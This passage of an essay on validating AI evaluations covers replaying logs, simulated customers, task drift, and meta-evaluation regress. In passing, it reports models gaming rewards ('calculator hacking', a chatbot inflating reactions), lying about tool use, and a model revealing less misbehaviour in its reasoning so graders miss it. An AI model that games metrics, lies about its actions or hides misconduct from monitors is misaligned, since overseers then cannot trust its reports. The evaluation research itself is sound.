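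The method is still in use. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, so graders that read this reasoning may miss more of Astra's misbehaviour, which would exaggerate the improvement.

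### Simulating the customer

Deployment Simulation regenerates only one reply. Williams and colleagues report that in early experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve their estimates. One reply may be enough to estimate how often a chatbot invents facts, but the shop wants to know whether a conversation ends with the problem solved. A logged customer can't answer a new question, so the shop needs somebody to play the customer.

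The bank Nubank has compared simulated customers with its real ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulator called Snowglobe on four released versions of the bank's card-delivery agent. Two of the paper's authors work for the company that makes Snowglobe. For each version, the researchers had 1,000 real conversations and generated 250 simulated ones, in which a language model also answered the agent's tool calls. They made four comparisons.

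First, simulated customers wrote more than real ones. They wrote a median of 111 words and 6 messages per conversation, compared with 19 words and 3 messages for real customers. As in τ-bench, an agent that struggles when customers leave out details would therefore look better in simulation than it is.

The second comparison used embeddings. In all four versions, the average simulated conversation was closer to the average real one than to the average of a set of real chats about other topics. This test is easy to pass, since even a simple prompt telling a model to act as a Nubank customer passed it. Snowglobe's conversations were closer to the real ones than the simple prompt's were in two versions, tied in one and farther away in one.

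For the third comparison, an LLM judge checked each conversation for five kinds of failure, such as mishandling a request for a replacement card. The table gives the average failure rate.

| Version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe correctly identified the best and worst versions, while the simple prompt rated the best version worst. The correlation between Snowglobe's rates and the real ones was 0.74, but with only four versions this is very weak evidence. Unrelated rates would produce a correlation at least that high about 13% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.77 to 0.99. Snowglobe put five of the six pairs of versions in the right order, but a random ranking would do at least as well one time in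 six.

The simulator also got the sizes of the differences wrong. Between versions 1 and 2, the real failure rate rose by 2.9 points and the simulated one by 22.5. Alcobaça and colleagues say that the simulator only needs to reveal differences large enough to affect a decision, and that live tests should settle the smaller ones. But a small real difference may look large in simulation, as this one did.

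In the last comparison, a blinded test, seven Nubank experts read 50 real and 50 simulated conversations with version 4, without the tool calls, and guessed which were which. They could often tell the difference, correctly identifying 42 of the real ones and 35 of the simulated ones, or 77% overall. By the formula for classifiers, that accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.5 between real and simulated conversations, though with 100 conversations that lower bound could be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.7.

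Nubank used the simulator to develop a broader agent that also handles other card problems. It tried five versions in simulation and chose the one with the fewest unnecessary transfers to human staff. In an A/B test against the old delivery agent, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 4.9 percentage points, and the satisfaction score rose by 36.7 points. Nubank later screened 29 configurations using other language models and A/B tested one of them with an improved prompt. The share completed without asking for a person rose by another 8.8 points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

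These results show that the simulator can help a team find a good agent. But as with Nubank's earlier variants, the rejected versions were never tried with customers, so the results don't show that the simulator ranks agents correctly. The first A/B test also compared two quite different products, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from choosing well among the five. Because a model made up the tool results, the simulation couldn't reveal a slow database or a failed refund.

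### What the system remembers about the user

Many chatbots use saved facts about a person or records of earlier chats. A test that sends each question to a model with no memory leaves out that information. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, measured the difference by asking 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste the same 13 questions into their own accounts. The researchers also sent the questions repeatedly to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without user history.

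The answers varied much more across real accounts. When asked for companies the user might like, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without a history and 35% of the time in users' accounts. They named Patagonia 91% and 37% of the time, respectively. Answers to two medical multiple-choice questions also varied more, although the right answer doesn't depend on who is asking. The researchers chose these two benchmark questions because the models already answered them inconsistently, so the results can't show how common the problem is.

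One study tested whether a user's history could change a benchmark score by running 514 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with ten simulated users. Each user had either an old conversation from a public collection or a short personal description placed before the question. Scores varied more between these users than between repeated runs without a history, by an amount comparable to the 3.7 points that separated first and fifth place on a public leaderboard. Gemini's scores were lower with every simulated user than in any run without one.

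The study has several weaknesses. Of the 1,606 people who started the survey, only 800 finished, and some dropped out because they didn't want to log in. Of the 32 usable links to participants' chats that the researchers checked, 27 contained the right answer to the right question, and 4 included earlier conversation that shouldn't have been there. The chat apps may also give the models instructions that the researchers' own tests lacked, so personal history may not explain the whole difference. More varied recommendations also aren't necessarily worse.

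Still, if the shop's agent reads a customer's profile and past chats, the shop can easily avoid this problem by logging what the agent could see at the time and supplying it in the test. Simulated histories work less well. In this study, the personal descriptions usually made the recommendations even more varied than those in real accounts.

### Replaying public conversations

Because outside researchers have no access to a company's logs, Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to publication in return for free access to older OpenAI models. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production conversations. They were right about which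 of two models would have the higher failure rate 63.9% of the time, only somewhat better than chance.

The substitute works best for ordinary chat. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* WildChat even reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a similar rate to live use. But in the six categories most closely tied to agent work, such as lying about tools, errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, so the sample contains few of the long tasks in which agents go wrong.

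External researchers usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error for presenting uncertain information as certain rose much more, by a factor of about 3. That behaviour is hard to detect without knowing what the model was unsure about.

### What would settle the question

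The best evidence would be a forecast that a developer registers before a release and scores afterwards. OpenAI has come close with GPT-5.4. It registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two errors in the baselines, both of which had favoured the simulation.

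| Forecasts | Against last release's rates | Against the stress set |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | Better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | Better in 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | Better in 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | Better in 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected, outcomes seen | Better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | Better in 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The p-values are for the average score across categories, not the number of wins. None of the three versions clearly beats the assumption that nothing will change, and whether the simulation beats the stress set depends on the version. Williams and colleagues say that the last result isn't confirmatory.

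OpenAI published its forecasts for GPT-5.5 before that release too, but then changed its simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare the forecasts with the live rates. A developer can avoid this by keeping a working copy of the old simulation and graders until it has scored the forecast. It should also publish the result of the same-model replay in advance, so readers know how large an error to expect.

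Other developers need to try this too. The forecasts so far all concern OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's graders scored them on OpenAI's traffic. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, but only the other three companies can check the results for their own models against live use. Companies that simulate customers could do something similar with A/B tests. Nubank, for instance, could register its simulator's ranking of several versions, including one or two the simulator would have rejected, and then test them all on small groups of customers.

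## Do past tasks represent future ones?

Suppose the online shop draws a perfect random sample of October's conversations and can replay every one exactly. It uses these conversations to approve an agent that will serve customers in December, when people are buying presents and worrying about delivery dates. The sample is evidence about December only if the requests stay similar, or change in ways the shop can allow for.

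People who sample evaluation tasks from logs tend to think that last month's requests are the best available guide to next month's. Critics answer that a release can change what customers ask, so old requests may be least reliable around a release, when a team most needs them.

### How fast the mix of tasks changes

Chatterji and colleagues tracked the topics of ChatGPT messages over a year:

| Topic | July 2024 | A year later |
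|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% |
| Multimedia | 2% | 7% |
| Everything else | 7% | 11% |

An evaluation set that exactly matched the topic mix of traffic in July 2024 would have been at a total variation distance of about 0.19 from the mix a year later. If tasks within each topic stayed equally hard, the set's average score could have been wrong by up to 19 points, though the actual error would normally be much smaller.

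The share of messages unrelated to work also rose, from 53% to 73%, mainly because existing users changed their habits. A team therefore can't avoid drift by sampling only its established customers. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical help fell partly because programmers switched to coding tools outside ChatGPT.

The mix of tasks can shift within a few months. In a March report on Claude use, Anthropic (2026) compared November 2025 with February 2026. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, a distance of about 0.07. But almost all the work tasks in the February sample had appeared in earlier samples, which suggests that people were mostly doing familiar things in new proportions. However, Anthropic sorts conversations using a list of tasks from existing jobs, and this may hide new kinds of request.

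### Four ways logs can mislead

What people use AI for varies with the calendar. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Two days later they had dropped sharply. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Coursework fell between November and February, partly because students in some countries were on winter break.

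Users whom the agent serves badly may leave, and the logs then contain fewer of their requests. Suppose 80 of the shop's customers ask routine questions and 20 have business accounts with complicated orders, and each writes once a month. The agent solves 90% of the routine requests and 40% of the business ones, or 80% overall. If the 12 business customers it failed leave, and it still solves 40% of requests from the other eight, next month's success rate rises to about 85% even though the agent hasn't improved.

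In Anthropic's data, people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The gap was still about 4 points after Anthropic adjusted for the task, model, country and type of use. These users may have learned to use Claude better. But Anthropic points out that its data don't include people who signed up a year ago and have since left. Those people may have had worse results, in which case leaving them out makes the gap look larger.

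Users also don't ask for things they think the system can't do. If the shop's agent has twice refused to change a delivery address, the customer will probably phone next time. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), six months after signing up, people had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first 28 days. That figure exaggerates the change in habits because it counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, even those they no longer do. Still, an evaluation set built from new users' requests would miss some of what the same people ask later.

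Finally, a new model changes what people ask. Multimedia messages jumped in April 2025 when ChatGPT gained new image tools, and stayed more common afterwards. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports another rise, to 7.8% of messages, after the company released a new image generator in April 2026.

People may word the same task differently when they use a better model. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,893 people each tried at least ten times to reproduce a picture using an image generator. The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2 or one of two versions of the newer DALL-E 3, without telling them which. People using DALL-E 3 with little or no automatic rewriting of their prompts produced closer copies than people using DALL-E 2. The researchers then ran the DALL-E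 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3, much as a team replays old requests on a new model. This produced only 51% of the improvement, and the other 49% came from people adapting their prompts to the better model.

A replay test would therefore have missed about half the benefit of that upgrade. For the shop, a replay test could instead overstate the benefit if customers respond to a better agent by bringing it harder problems.

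### What reweighting can repair

Reweighting works when the old set contains tasks of every relevant kind and the team can estimate their future shares. Suppose 70% of October's requests are about parcel tracking and 30% are about refunds. The new agent solves 90% of the tracking requests and 80% of the refund requests, or 87% overall. If last year's logs show that refunds rose to half of all requests in January, the shop can forecast a success rate of 85% for the coming January. The shop has to assume that January's refund requests will be no harder than October's.

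Now suppose the new agent can change delivery addresses, which the old one couldn't do. Nobody asked for this in October, so the set contains no such tasks. After the release, address changes make up 20% of requests, while tracking and refunds keep their proportions within the rest. If the agent solves a share s of the address changes, its overall success rate is

0.8 × 87% + 0.2 × s.

This could be anything from 69.6% to 89.6%. Reweighting October's tasks can't narrow the range, because none of them provides information about s. In October the shop doesn't know the 20% figure either. It could write address-change tests based on its telephone records, but then it would be relying on a source of tasks other than its chat logs.

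The shop could partly correct for the loss of dissatisfied customers by giving more weight to the eight remaining business customers, but they may have stayed because their orders were simpler. A better option is to sample the requests customers made in their first month, including customers who later left. This still misses people who heard that the agent was useless and never tried it.

Changes in wording are harder to account for, because they happen only after people have used the new model. A team might ask a language model to update the old requests, but the image experiment gives some reason for caution. In the second version of DALL-E 3, GPT-4 automatically rewrote people's prompts, which reduced the newer model's advantage by 58%. The rewriting was meant to improve the pictures, not to imitate experienced users, so the experiment didn't test the idea directly.

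### A benchmark built from two periods

*RealClawBench* shows how to build tasks from one period and check them against a later one. It draws its tasks from logs of OpenClaw, an agent that developers use to inspect code, edit files and run commands. For each chosen session, it rebuilds the starting files, rewrites the request to make sense on its own, and adds a program to check the result. It chooses sessions before applying quality filters, so that the filters don't determine the intended mix of tasks.

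The earlier period began with 450,766 calls to the underlying models, which made up 110,170 sessions. The researchers then repeated the same procedure on later logs:

| Stage | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with tools available | 76,155 | 11,638 |
| Left after removing automated messages | 40,713 | 3,505 |
| Left after quality filters | 6,995 | 606 |
| Result that a program could check | 5,260 | 512 |
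| Final tasks | 281 | 34 |

The measure of drift was Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. The largest divergence between the two periods was 0.0411, for the number of tools available. For the type of task, it was at most 0.0210. A divergence of 0.0210 is small but not trivial, because two categories that moved from equal shares to about 67% and 33% would give a similar figure.

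In a separate comparison of task categories, the benchmark was also about equally close to the earlier and later live sessions, with total variation distances of 0.271 and 0.263. SWE-bench was much farther from both, at 0.804 and 0.823. Over this interval, the age of the logs affected the match to live use far less than the source of the tasks did.

This finding may not generalise far, for two reasons. Cleaning removed 47% of the earlier sessions but 70% of the later ones, so the drift figures understate how much the raw traffic changed. The sessions also all came from employees of one organisation. Employees can't switch to a competitor's agent as easily as the shop's customers can switch to another shop, so this is a weak test of what happens when dissatisfied users leave.

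The 14 models ranked somewhat differently on the 34 later tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from twelfth to fifth, and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from fourth to ninth. The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of about 0.65. But a score of 60% on 34 tasks has a standard error of up to about 8 points, so chance may explain much of the difference.

### The projectibility objection

A sceptic can accept all these figures and still deny that they justify a forecast. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) uses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term "projectibility" for the question of whether a result on observed cases can justifiably be extended to particular unobserved ones. Suppose every emerald examined before a certain date is green. This fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, but it fits equally well the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue", meaning green if first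 examined before that date and blue otherwise. The two hypotheses differ only about emeralds not examined before that date.

The shop has a more realistic version of this problem. If its agent solved 90% of logged requests, it may solve 90% of whatever customers want, or only 90% of what they have learned to ask this agent. Both descriptions fit every logged conversation, but they lead to different forecasts once the agent improves and customers begin to ask for more. Another million conversations with the old agent might not help the shop choose between them.

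Mukundan and colleagues make a similar argument mathematically. Let p(o) be the distribution of recorded observations and q(z | o) a proposed link between those observations and a hidden cause z. The joint distribution p(o)q(z | o) gives the same distribution of records whatever q is, so even perfect knowledge of the records can't show which q is right. If disputed charges fall from 5% to 2% of the shop's chats, there may be fewer disputes, or customers may have given up on the agent and started phoning. The logs are the same in both cases, but only in the second would a better agent bring disputes back to the chat.

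They apply this concern to open-ended conversations with language models. What a user writes next may depend on the model's replies, the interface and the user's task, so past conversations alone can't identify the process that will produce future ones. They argue that a team can't defend an average benchmark score as a guarantee about future use unless it can justify its assumptions about that process.

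Logs alone can't guarantee what future tasks will be, but that doesn't mean forecasts based on them are usually wrong. The figures above suggest that the mix of tasks often changes gradually. Other kinds of validation also rely on past observations, whether from an A/B test in October or from support experts' experience with past customers. However, experts can explain why customers ask what they ask, and may foresee that a new address tool will attract new requests.

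Mukundan and colleagues accept that a narrow, well-defined workflow may support a forecast. For broader products, they recommend testing a range of plausible situations and making narrower claims. The shop can better justify a forecast if its agent only handles returns through a fixed form than if customers can type anything.

### Refreshing the set without losing comparisons

The practical reply to the sceptic is to treat a score as temporary. Reynolds recommends testing a claim about a later period on data from that period, or stating in advance what would require a retest. The shop could refresh its set every quarter, and sooner if the mix of conversations changes too much. Two random samples of 400 conversations from unchanged traffic will differ by a total variation distance of about 0.05 on the shop's four categories, so refreshing early only when the distance exceeds 0.10 would avoid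 most false alarms. Between refreshes, the shop can reweight the existing tasks to match each category's current share of traffic.

The shop should also give each score an expiry date. It might write that a result covers English-language chats about orders, for one version of the agent, until 31 January. The shop should bring the date forward if it adds a tool, changes the model or opens the agent to a new country. An expiry date prevents people from quoting last spring's score as though it described current customers, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

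Refreshing the set makes scores harder to compare. Suppose Version 1 of the agent scored 82% on the spring set. When the shop runs both versions on the autumn set, Version 1 scores 74% and Version 2 scores 79%. Version 2 is 5 points better on current tasks, but its score is lower than Version 1's spring score because the tasks have become harder.

The shop can make this comparison only if Version 1 still runs. The shop should keep the same core of perhaps 100 tasks in every set, in case a supplier withdraws the old model. This comparison is still fairly rough. If the two versions get different results on 20 of the 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference in their scores is about 4 points. The core tasks also get out of date, and developers may learn to do well on them, so the shop should report the core score separately from the score on recent tasks.

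*RealClawBench* freezes and numbers each release, and records its log period, the number of sessions left at each stage, the sampling weights and the measured drift. Anyone comparing two releases can then see whether the tasks or the selection method changed. Refreshing the benchmark takes considerable work, though. The later period's 11,638 sessions produced only 34 tasks, and people had to check each one for private information.

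None of this shows what customers will ask a new agent once they can use it. To find out, the shop needs to release the agent in stages. If it gives the agent to 5% of customers and they start 2,500 conversations in a month, about 500 of those would be the address changes from the earlier example. That is enough to estimate the agent's success rate on address changes to within about 4 percentage points. The shop can add some of these requests to its evaluation set before giving the agent to everyone else.

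A trial should assign customers, rather than individual conversations, to the new agent so that people have time to learn what it can do. One month may still be too short, since people seem to keep trying new kinds of tasks for at least six months.

### Scoring old sets against later traffic

A team could measure how quickly its evaluation set goes out of date by freezing the set, the grader and a forecast, then grading random samples of live conversations one, three and six months later. It should also run the original agent on the later requests to separate changes in the tasks from changes in the agent.

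The team could compare the original forecast with one that reweights the old tasks and another based on a refreshed set. If reweighting does as well as refreshing, the proportions have changed but the tasks within each category are much the same. If refreshing does clearly better, the team needs new tasks. The trial should include at least one major release, because six months without one can't show how customers respond to a new model.

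Seegmiller and Preum ran a related experiment using WildChat. They divided its English prompts into 12 consecutive periods and trained small models on conversations up to different dates. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers to later prompts with those of a model trained on more recent conversations. For example, on prompts from period 7, a model trained on data up to period 3 lost 53% of comparisons with a model trained on data up to period 7, and won about 30%. The older model tended to lose more often as the gap between periods grew.

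This shows that old conversations become less useful for training, but not necessarily for testing. The newer training data may also have contained better answers, since WildChat's replies came from several OpenAI models. Researchers could use the same collection to test a fixed group of models on each period's prompts and see how long their ranking stays the same.

Forecasts of the task mix are easier to check. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers topics of ChatGPT use from July 2024 to September 2026, so anyone can measure how far topic shares have drifted. It leaves out business accounts and Codex, and topic shares alone can't show whether the tasks within a topic have become harder. Only companies with their own logs can check changes in difficulty for their products. If a company's forecasts remain accurate for six months across several releases, it has good reason to let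 its evaluation scores expire after six months. If the forecasts fail after each new model, the old score should expire when the next model is released.

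## Does checking evaluations with evaluations ever end?

Suppose the online shop checks its LLM judge against its support experts. To check the experts, it compares their verdicts with the record of which problems stayed solved for seven days. But that record also counts problems as solved when customers gave up, so the shop hires a researcher to phone some of those customers, and the researcher may ask leading questions. The shop learns something at each step, but each new check could also be wrong.

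The regress of meta-evaluation turns this worry into an argument:

1. A team should rely on a check only if it has validated that check.
2. The only way to validate a check is to compare it with another check.
3. The comparison counts for nothing unless the team should rely on the other check.
4. No check can support itself, either directly or through a circle of other checks.
5. A team can make only a finite number of comparisons.
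6. Therefore, no team should rely on any check.

The conclusion follows from the premises, because a finite chain of checks that never circles back has to end at a check that nobody has validated. Anyone who wants to use evaluations therefore has to reject a premise, and the four views of validation reject different ones.

| View | What it denies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from logs | Comparison is the only way to validate | An outsider can inspect how the team drew the sample |
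| Predicting live outcomes | Every check needs validation | The outcome is what the team wanted to know in the first place |
| Agreeing with other evaluations | Checks can't support one another in a circle | Independent checks seldom make the same mistake |
| Agreeing with human judges | Every check needs validation | For many tasks, careful human judgement defines the right answer |

These views can all accept the premise that an unvalidated check provides no evidence, but that may be the weakest premise. A judge that is right 70% of the time provides some evidence even if nobody has measured its accuracy. The shop only needs a reason to think the judge does better than chance, which is much less than full validation.

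### Scriven and the cost of checking

The philosopher Michael Scriven coined the term "meta-evaluation" in a report to the Urban Institute, which had commissioned evaluations of several housing projects and found that it couldn't compare them. His first article on the subject appeared in 1969. In *Meta-Evaluation Revisited* (2009), he agreed that meta-evaluators need evaluating too but denied that this leads to an infinite regress. One reason is that the money runs out. A $100,000 programme might have a $10,000 evaluation and a $1,000 meta-evaluation, with about $100 for checking the meta-evaluation. If every level costs a tenth of the one before, all the checking together costs at most about $11,111.

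Checking is affordable, but a cheap check can still overturn an expensive evaluation. Scriven warns that a reviewer who works through a report line by line may miss that the evaluator studied the wrong thing. A reviewer who noticed this in a $1,000 review would reverse the result of a $10,000 evaluation.

The regress is harmless if each new check can change the conclusion by less than the one before. For example, if successive checks could move the shop's estimate of its success rate by at most 8 points, then 4, then 2 and so on, they could move it by at most 16 points in total, and the shop could stop early with little risk. The regress is harmful if every check could move the estimate by another 8 points, or if the first check gives no support until the last one is secure.

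Scriven's other reason is that evaluators and meta-evaluators evaluate each other. The shop's experts and a reviewer can point out each other's mistakes, so they don't need a higher evaluator to check them both. This works best when the two have different assumptions, and Scriven advises choosing a "smart enemy" or a tough rival as the meta-evaluator, such as the runner-up for the contract.

### How much a chain of agreement guarantees

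Suppose the judge and the experts give the same pass-or-fail verdict on 90% of conversations, and the experts' verdicts match the seven-day outcome on 80%. The judge's own verdicts could then match the outcome on anywhere from 70% to 90% of conversations, so agreement with validated experts isn't enough to validate the shop's judge.

Out of 100 conversations, the judge disagrees with the experts on 10, and the experts are wrong about the outcome on 20. If all 10 disagreements fall among those 20, the judge corrects half of the experts' mistakes and matches the outcome on 90. If they all fall among the 80 that the experts got right, the judge adds 10 mistakes and matches the outcome on 70. If the disagreements are independent of the experts' mistakes, the judge agrees with correct experts in 72% of conversations (0.9 × 0.8) and disagrees with mistaken experts in another 2% (0.1 × 0.2), so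 it matches the outcome in 74%.

Suppose the shop adds two more links. The seven-day record agrees 90% of the time with what customers say on the phone, which agrees 90% of the time with an investigator's findings.

| The judge compared with | Possible match | Match if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90% | 90% |
| Seven-day record | 70–90% | 74% |
| Customers' own accounts | 60–100% | 69% |
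| Investigator's findings | 50–100% | 65% |

Each link in the chain of checks looks respectable, but each one widens the range of plausible accuracy for the judge. By the fourth link, that range includes accuracy no better than a coin toss. This kind of regress is harmful because extra checking leaves the shop less certain about the judge.

The shop can avoid the chain by comparing the judge directly with the outcome. If the judge matches the outcome in 150 of 200 random conversations with known outcomes, the match rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 81%. The experts' accuracy no longer matters, and the only remaining error is sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. To compare the judge with the investigator's findings, the shop would likewise need to send the investigator a random sample of conversations that the judge has graded.

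With a sample like this, the shop can use even a judge it has reason to distrust. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a review of how economists can measure things with AI, describes a correction that works however biased the AI is. The shop takes the judge's average over all conversations and subtracts the judge's average error in the random sample. If the judge passes 82% of last month's conversations and 82% of the sample, but only 75% of the sample was resolved, the average error is 7 percentage points and the corrected rate is 75%.

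A bad judge makes the corrected estimate less precise, but not biased. With 50 mismatches in 200 conversations, the margin of error is about 7 points, slightly worse than the 6 points the shop would get from the 200 outcomes alone. This judge adds nothing, since one that passed every conversation would also match the outcome 75% of the time. With the same bias but only 20 mismatches, the margin would be about 4 points. The method relies on the random draw and the recorded outcomes, and doesn't assume the judge is valid.

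### Stopping at people or at outcomes

People who stop at human judgement or user outcomes think the chain has a natural end. They are right that a goal doesn't need validating in the way a measurement does. If the shop wants its customers' problems solved, it doesn't need to check whether "problems solved" correlates with something else. Someone might argue that the shop should care about something different, but that is a disagreement about goals, which another evaluation wouldn't settle.

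Teams record something close to the goal rather than the goal itself. The seven-day record misses customers who gave up. Meta's Love Reactions rose when its chatbot learned to say goodbye. Experts who haven't heard that the refund period is now 30 days will agree with each other and still be wrong. In each case, the team stopped checking too early, because a further check could find the mistake.

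Stopping at expert judgment makes more sense for deciding whether an apology sounds sincere, where there is little else to consult, than for deciding whether the agent quoted the right refund period, which anyone can look up.

### Checks that support one another

The philosopher Ian Hacking gave an example of mutual support. Biologists see the same pattern of dots, called dense bodies, in cells under ordinary, fluorescence and electron microscopes. The microscopes work on different physical principles, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they all produced the same false pattern. A biologist can therefore reasonably believe the dots are real without first proving that any one microscope is reliable.

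With three independent checks, agreement can even reveal how accurate each one is. Dell and Rambachan explain that this requires no correct answers, as long as the checks err independently and each does better than chance. Suppose three judges grade the same replies, and each is equally accurate on good and bad ones. Judges A and B agree on 74% of replies, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If a is A's accuracy, then

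(2a − 1)² = (2 × 0.74 − 1) × (2 × 0.66 − 1) / (2 × 0.62 − 1) = 0.64,

so A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. The equations have a second solution, in which the judges are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and the assumption that they do better than chance rules it out.

This comes close to ending the regress by agreement alone, but it fails badly when errors aren't independent. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and always make the same mistakes, they will agree on every reply, and the formula will rate all three as perfect. Dell and Rambachan expect AI models to share errors because they have similar designs, training text and human feedback, and some learn from the output of others. They cite evidence that leading models tend to fail on the same questions, and that more capable models fail more similarly. Three LLM judges are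 therefore much less independent than three kinds of microscope. Many of the safety benchmarks that Desai and colleagues compared disagree with each other, but that doesn't show which of them are right either.

### Weber's detectors and the experimenter's regress

Physicists once faced a similar problem, with no agreed answer to check their experiments against. In 1969 Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves, faint disturbances predicted by Einstein's theory. His detector was a large aluminium bar that should vibrate as a wave passed, and it seemed to register about seven a day, far more than theories of the universe allowed. Six other experiments then found nothing. But according to Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Weber found fault with all six, and his own critics found fault with five of them.

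The sociologist Harry Collins used this dispute to illustrate what he called the experimenter's regress. To know whether a detector works, physicists have to know whether there are waves for it to detect, but they need a working detector to find that out. A shop that evaluates its agent has a similar problem if it can judge an evaluation only by whether the verdict on the agent is correct. Collins reported that scientists also judged the rival experiments by factors such as the laboratory's reputation and the experimenter's personality. He concluded that no purely scientific criterion had settled the matter.

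Allan Franklin, a philosopher of science, disagrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which Franklin co-wrote, describes how Weber's critics calibrated their detectors by feeding in pulses of known energy. The critics detected the pulses with their own method of analysis but not with Weber's, and Weber's detectors didn't pick them up either. Weber replied that real waves might last longer than the pulses. The critics then searched for longer signals and ran Weber's analysis on their own data, and still found nothing.

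Weber's critics also found that a programming error had produced false matches between his two detectors, and that he had reported matches between recordings made four hours apart. These errors are the strongest part of Franklin's case, because anyone could recognise them without taking a side on whether gravitational waves exist.

Collins answers that calibration didn't have to end the dispute, because one could argue about whether an artificial pulse behaves like a gravitational wave. One researcher did object that a pulse at one end of a bar differs from a wave acting on the whole bar. Collins thinks Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept the calibration, though he denies calling Weber's critics irrational.

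Franklin and Collins disagree less than they seem to. Franklin concedes that this case was unusual, and that the test signal is clearly adequate in most experiments. Collins accepts that the circle is easy to break when everyone agrees on what success looks like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* quotes his example of a laser that should be able to vaporise concrete, so nobody could doubt whether it was working. It is similarly clear whether a refund has reached a customer's bank account. Whether a chatbot is being deceptive is often harder to settle, as it was with whether Weber had found gravitational waves.

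### Planting known failures

Evaluators can copy the physicists' calibration by planting failures and seeing whether an evaluation finds them. Suppose the shop takes 100 replies that its experts have checked against the current policy. It changes one fact in 50 of them, such as the refund period or the order number, then shuffles all 100 and gives them to the judge. If the judge flags 45 of the altered replies and 3 of the others, it has caught 90% of the planted failures, with a false alarm rate of 6%. Nobody has to debate which replies are bad, because the shop knows which ones it altered.

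Collins's objection applies here too, because planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones. The shop can test this by giving the judge 20 confirmed failures from customer complaints. If it catches only 12, or 60%, the planted ones were probably too easy, and the shop shouldn't use the 90% figure to estimate how many failures it is missing. Complaints are an imperfect sample too, since they include only failures that customers noticed.

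You learn more about a judge when it misses an error than when it catches one. A judge that overlooks an obviously wrong refund period isn't fit to enforce the refund policy, however closely it agrees with experts. But even if it catches that error, it may still fail to flag a reply that is accurate but confusing.

The shop can also test the whole evaluation set by planting a failure in the agent. For example, it can disconnect the agent from the courier's data and run the evaluation again. If the score barely moves, the set hardly tests parcel tracking. The two evaluation sets that left out tracking questions would both fail this check, even though they ranked three models identically. But someone has to choose what to break, so planting failures can't reveal kinds of task that nobody has considered, and a random sample from the logs is better for finding those.

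### How thermometers improved without a correct thermometer

The first thermometer makers had no correct thermometer to copy. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, gives typical readings for mercury, alcohol and water thermometers. All three read 0°C in freezing water and 100°C in boiling water, but when the mercury one reads 50°C, the alcohol one reads 44°C and the water one 26°C. Finding out which liquid expands evenly as temperature rises would require already knowing the temperature.

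In the 1840s the French scientist Henri Victor Regnault made progress by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. As Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) recounts, mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures. Air thermometers were much more consistent, since changing the density of the air inside them shifted the readings by no more than about 0.3°C. A type of thermometer that gives different readings at the same temperature can't be a good standard, although consistency didn't prove that air thermometers were correct.

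The shop can run a similar test on its LLM judge by rewording the judge's instructions without changing their meaning and counting how many verdicts change. LLM judges often do badly on this test. Dell and Rambachan describe a replication of labelling tasks from 21 published studies, in which a handful of paraphrased prompts could make almost any hypothesis look statistically significant. Consistency is necessary but not enough, because a judge that approves every reply will be perfectly consistent.

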